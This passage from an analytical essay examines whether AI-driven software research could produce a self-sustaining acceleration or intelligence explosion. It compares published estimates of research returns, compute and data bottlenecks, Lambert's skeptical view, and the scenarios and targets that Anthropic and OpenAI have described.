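A loop with r below 1 can still prolong a gain. In the second case, if people do all the research, a one-off doubling of their effort would keep growth above its old rate for 0.8 doublings of A. If AI does the research, those 0.8 doublings bring more AI researchers, who extend the faster growth by another 0.64 doublings, then 0.51, and so on, for a total of four. By the time growth returns to its old rate, the company's software is 16 times as good, instead of 1.7 times.

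The value of r determines whether successive doublings get shorter or longer, but not by how much. With a λ of 0.06 and a β of 0.05, r is also 1.2, yet each doubling takes 99.3 percent as long as the last, and ten of them take 58 months. An r above 1 is therefore consistent with either a dramatic speed-up over a decade or a barely noticeable one.

In the first case the doubling times shrink so steadily that infinitely many doublings would fit into seven and a half years. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what any program can do on a given set of chips, and r must fall as software approaches it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs, from an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. Most people who write about a "software intelligence explosion"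 mean something closer to a self-sustaining acceleration.

The formula doesn't require AI to reach a particular level of intelligence for the speed-up to feed on itself. This is the main point of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which places the threshold where a small improvement in AI raises research productivity enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of further progress. A system better than every human researcher could still be below that threshold if the remaining ideas were hard enough to find.

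### Estimates of r

Nobody can observe r directly, because AI has never done all of the research, so economists estimate it from years when people did the work. If software improved at a steady pace, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if software and research effort both doubled every year, r would be 1.

Tadepalli collects the published estimates. Two come from Forethought, a research institute whose staff have argued that a software explosion is likely enough to prepare for. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated it at 1.2. Ege Erdil and colleagues earlier studied computer chess, where decades of ratings show how strong the programs were at each date.

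| Field | Estimate by | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Language models, mainly the compute needed to run them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

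Most of the central values are above 1, but all except one of the ranges include 1. Computer chess, the field with the best data, has the lowest value, which is a reason for caution about the others. However, chess programs may be closer to their limit than language models are.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who produced two of these estimates for Epoch AI, think the evidence is much weaker than the numbers make it look. To get the values in the table, they measured research effort by counting published papers. Counting only language-model papers misses relevant work from other fields. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which let information skip a layer, and that idea owes much to computer vision. Adding every vision paper would capture that work but also include a lot that is irrelevant.

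They also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute 3.7-fold, while software improved threefold a year. With two thirds of the weight on compute, combined effort grew 3.2-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.96, half the value from papers. This estimate leaves out universities, whose ideas OpenAI also uses. If academic research grew more slowly, total effort did too, and r should be higher. If total effort had only doubled each year, the same software progress would imply an r of 1.6.

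The data on results are no better. For language models, they give only an average rate of improvement over many years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress, though they suspect that reasoning models broke the trend. Some earlier fits produced a λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace.

They doubt the model as well as the data. Jones built it for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, but here it is applied to research effort that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. It sets no limit on how much work can proceed at once, so an infinite number of researchers would produce infinite progress immediately, when in reality they would still have to wait for their experiments. The model also treats an improvement in AI's ability as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Infinitely many copies of GPT-2,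 a language model from 2019, would probably contribute very little to research, and nobody knows how many average researchers a brilliant one is worth.

Ho and Whitfill therefore propose three kinds of experiment. The first would train models with different combinations of old and new methods and data, to find out how much of the measured progress comes from better data. The second would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. The third would take methods that work in small runs and test them in large ones. A test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it, and researchers would still need a model to interpret the results.

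### Better AI and cheaper AI

Tadepalli deals with part of the GPT-2 problem by splitting r in two. In the Jones model, enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and assumes that AI can do some research tasks and not others, however many copies a company runs. For the speed-up to feed on itself, research must then make AI cheaper to run on the tasks it can already do, which provides more AI researchers, and extend AI to more of the remaining tasks. Both must happen quickly enough, and if the second is too slow, the tasks that still need people will limit the pace of research.

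Tadepalli estimates how fast the remaining human tasks disappear by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks METR uses. Long tasks are rare enough among them that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. After allowing for the part of the time horizon's growth that comes from larger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1. The return for cheaper AI is only 1.07. Both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations that varied the inputs within plausible ranges, and in 80 percent the cost of running AI was the tighter limit.

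Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion. The result for human tasks also looks too optimistic, because it assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon. At OpenAI, agents fail at many requests that would take a person a few minutes, and agents doing open-ended research have failed because of poor judgement rather than the length of the task. If the last tasks left to humans are hard for reasons other than length, longer time horizons won't let AI take them over at the rate the result assumes.

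The result for cheaper AI depends on which measure of progress you trust. The next table divides the estimate of progress from each of Tadepalli's four sources by the same growth in research effort, about 2.4-fold a year.

| What became cheaper | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Running an open model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Pre-training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
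| Training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training a language model, counting only methods that help equally at every scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 |

The last row comes from a study that retrained old designs with and without later inventions. It accounted for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from methods that help more as training runs get larger, so much of that progress might stop if training runs stopped growing. A large part of the disagreement about r is therefore about how software would progress at a fixed scale. Nobody has seen this, because training runs grew throughout the period.

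Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by asking how much each improvement in AI adds to research today. They assume that doubling research effort doubles the software level, which adds about 4.5 points to Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must double research effort again, so research effort must rise by about 15 percent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. If Claude made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, as they said in March, each point raised their productivity by 9 percent. To reach the threshold, they would have had to become about nine times as productive. The true gain per point is probably below 9 percent, since people overestimate how much AI helps them and labour is only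 one input to research.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise in the return per point, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect that return to be growing. Anthropic's informal polls in October gave an uplift of about 12, three times the March figure. If both polls were accurate, the latest gains would meet the threshold as long as the models had improved by fewer than 8 points in between, or fewer than about 4 if labour is 55 percent of research effort. The polls are much too imprecise to establish whether the loop has crossed the threshold, but they show that it could have done so recently even if the average doesn't reflect it.

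### Compute as a brake

A formula like Greenblatt's multiplies r by labour's exponent when compute is held fixed. Ho and Whitfill put that exponent at about a third. This lowers their central estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other central estimates also fall below 1. Only the top of the range for language models stays above 1, at 1.07.

This reduction applies if better software provides more AI researchers but no more experiments. If it also halves the compute each experiment uses, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so both inputs double and r keeps its full value. The lower r applies if useful experiments must grow along with frontier models. Different assumptions on this point also produced the two opposite estimates of how well labour replaces compute.

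Even a firm ceiling could leave room for a lot of progress. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's objection that a software-driven acceleration would last only until compute became the bottleneck, then calculates that, under one plausible formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress about 30-fold. In the first of the three invented cases, extra effort alone raises growth 30-fold once A is about 290 times its starting level, or after eight doublings. The ceiling would slow progress well before that, because returns fall gradually as it gets closer. But a company that had improved its software only 50-fold on the same chips would still have changed the world's AI a great deal, even if the acceleration then stopped.

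More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and this can sustain an acceleration that software alone could not. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to Cunningham and colleagues, although outside investors still finance much of their spending. This loop is slower than the software one because it depends on building chips, power stations and data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first quarter of 2026.

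The speed-up may also be limited to part of the work. Suppose two processes each use half of a model's training compute, and agents can improve only one of them. Even if they make that process 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that process achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and it resembles the jump in the apple-picking model. Anyone measuring r during the spurt would find a value that looked permanent.

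### Forethought on data

Another objection is that models will run out of material to learn from. Forethought concluded that a lack of data would slow an explosion but not stop it from accelerating. It argues that the quantity of data matters least, because software progress includes learning the same things from less data, and experiments can reuse the same data many times.

Quality is a more serious problem, because AI that surpasses the experts can no longer improve by copying them. A model that needs many examples to learn something may also be worse at using its own new method than at using the old one. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of explanations, discussions and programs that people wrote, and no such material will exist for a replacement that AI invents. Forethought calls this disadvantage a paradigm tax.

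The reply is that these handicaps apply to every step, so they delay progress, but each doubling still takes less time than the one before. If the extra work of getting better data makes every doubling take 50 percent longer, doublings of 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months become 9, 8.4 and 7.8 months.

That is correct if the handicap stays the same. In this example, however, an increase in the handicap of just over 7 percent per doubling would cancel the acceleration. It seems quite possible that examples become harder to produce the further they exceed human ability, since people can no longer help to check them. But the handicap could also shrink, because each generation of AI would be better at producing and checking examples. Forethought expects AI eventually to learn from as few examples as people do, after which the handicap would disappear. It cites the fact that one learning method mastered both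 chess and Go as evidence that a method found inside a data centre would also work elsewhere.

Forethought concedes more to another objection, that software progress may depend on growing training runs. If progress would be half as fast without that growth, r would also be halved, for example from 1.2 to 0.6, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Forethought classifies this as a compute bottleneck and so keeps its conclusion about data, but the classification doesn't affect how likely an explosion is.

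### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a machine-learning researcher, accepts that AI is becoming central to its own development but does not expect this to make progress explosive. He writes in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that explosive progress would require models to be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process not to lose efficiency. He thinks friction undermines all three conditions, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

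Part of the friction is that agents are good at lowering one score, such as a small model's loss, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful to people. Lambert says over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, which developers must gain without damaging the model's other abilities. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate about AutoML, software that searched for model designs automatically, but says AutoML never changed his job.

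Adding more agents also has diminishing returns. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but fewer people can make good use of 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model tend to propose the same solutions. Finally, people decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute, and Lambert doesn't expect them to hand that decision to AI, though he considers this the smallest obstacle.

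In the growth model, duplicated work lowers λ, and the growing complexity of AI systems raises β. The estimates of r already include the duplication and complexity of past research, so Lambert's argument counts against them only if these problems are worse for agents than they were for people. There is some evidence that they are. In Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, agents soon settled on similar ideas unless people gave them different starting points. With a β of 0.5, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.5 would bring r down to 1. But assigning different starting points took very little effort, and future models may learn to divide up a problem themselves.

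Lambert's forecast is also closer to the others than it sounds. The capabilities index rises by roughly the same amount each time software efficiency (A) multiplies by a given factor, so a straight line on the index means exponential growth in A. If staff and compute keep growing, the model predicts a straight line on the index for any r below 1. Lambert doesn't say which scale he has in mind.

He wrote soon after Karpathy published autoresearch, and he predicted that 2026 would feel like a huge step. METR's finding that Anthropic has sped up is therefore consistent with his view. He would be wrong if the pace kept rising after companies had automated the easiest work.

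### Anthropic's scenarios and OpenAI's target

In one of three possible futures Anthropic describes, progress stalls because larger training runs stop producing better models, models turn out to need a new idea to acquire research judgement, or chips and electricity run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because every ability it can measure has so far followed the same rising curve. This is weak evidence, since a curve that later flattens looks much like an exponential at first.

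Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the development while people choose directions and judge results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic argues that such gains would keep compounding even if Claude never acquires good research judgement, but this requires the human share of the work to keep shrinking. If people must always do 5 percent of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20-fold, however good the agents become. If the human share halves with each generation of models, the limit rises to 40-fold, then 80-fold, and the gains do compound. This is Tadepalli's condition about human tasks in another form, and it is difficult to see how the share could keep halving if the last few percent consist of the judgement that models lack.

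In Anthropic's remaining scenario, AI builds its successors without people, and the pace depends entirely on the available compute and how efficiently AI uses it. Full automation removes the human limit, but the third case in the table above, in which fixed compute lowers r to 0.66, still applies. Research could then speed up greatly once and gradually slow down afterwards.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an AI research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher, able to run independent projects, by March 2028. It announced the intern on time and reports strong progress towards the researcher, which it now describes as working under human supervision. OpenAI also says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it shouldn't necessarily aim to get there rapidly.

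OpenAI's target concerns whether AI can do the research, which is where the loop begins. Forethought places the start of an explosion at the point where a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. It guesses that using both would then be perhaps ten times as fast as using people alone. OpenAI could reach that point on schedule, and r could still be 0.8.

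Other forecasts also mix the two questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines software and training compute, would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave 8 percent. Clark, of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because AI could build a successor without tripling that growth. The two lower forecasts also predate most of the acceleration that METR has since measured at Anthropic.

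### What one acceleration says about r

That acceleration shows that better models now speed up research, which was still uncertain in early 2025. The feedback loop depends on this link, but a doubled pace is possible whether r is above or below 1.

With a λ of 0.6, growth doubles whenever research effort rises 3.2-fold, whatever β is. The rise might come from agents, extra staff or more compute. What happens next depends on β. Suppose that software now doubles every six months, AI does all the research from here on and no other input grows:

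| Further doublings of A | Length of a doubling if r is 1.2 | Length of a doubling if r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 | 5.6 months | 6.7 months |
| 5 | 4.2 months | 10.1 months |

After one more doubling, the two cases differ by about a month, which is far too little to detect when METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. After five doublings, the difference would be obvious. In practice, the difference would take longer to see because companies will keep adding chips, and growing inputs can hold the pace steady or raise it even if r is well below 1.

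The gradual spread of automation makes the early signs even harder to interpret. While AI is taking over more kinds of tasks, research effort can rise faster than the software level, which is enough to speed up progress. Once AI does nearly everything it can, this source of growth runs out, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on r. A company whose progress is accelerating might therefore be in a self-reinforcing loop, or partway through a transition to a higher but constant speed.

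The acceleration also makes the usual estimate of r too low. Dividing the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort gives the right answer only if software has been improving at a steady pace. When the pace is rising, part of the recent effort has gone into raising the growth rate and has not yet fully affected the level of the software.
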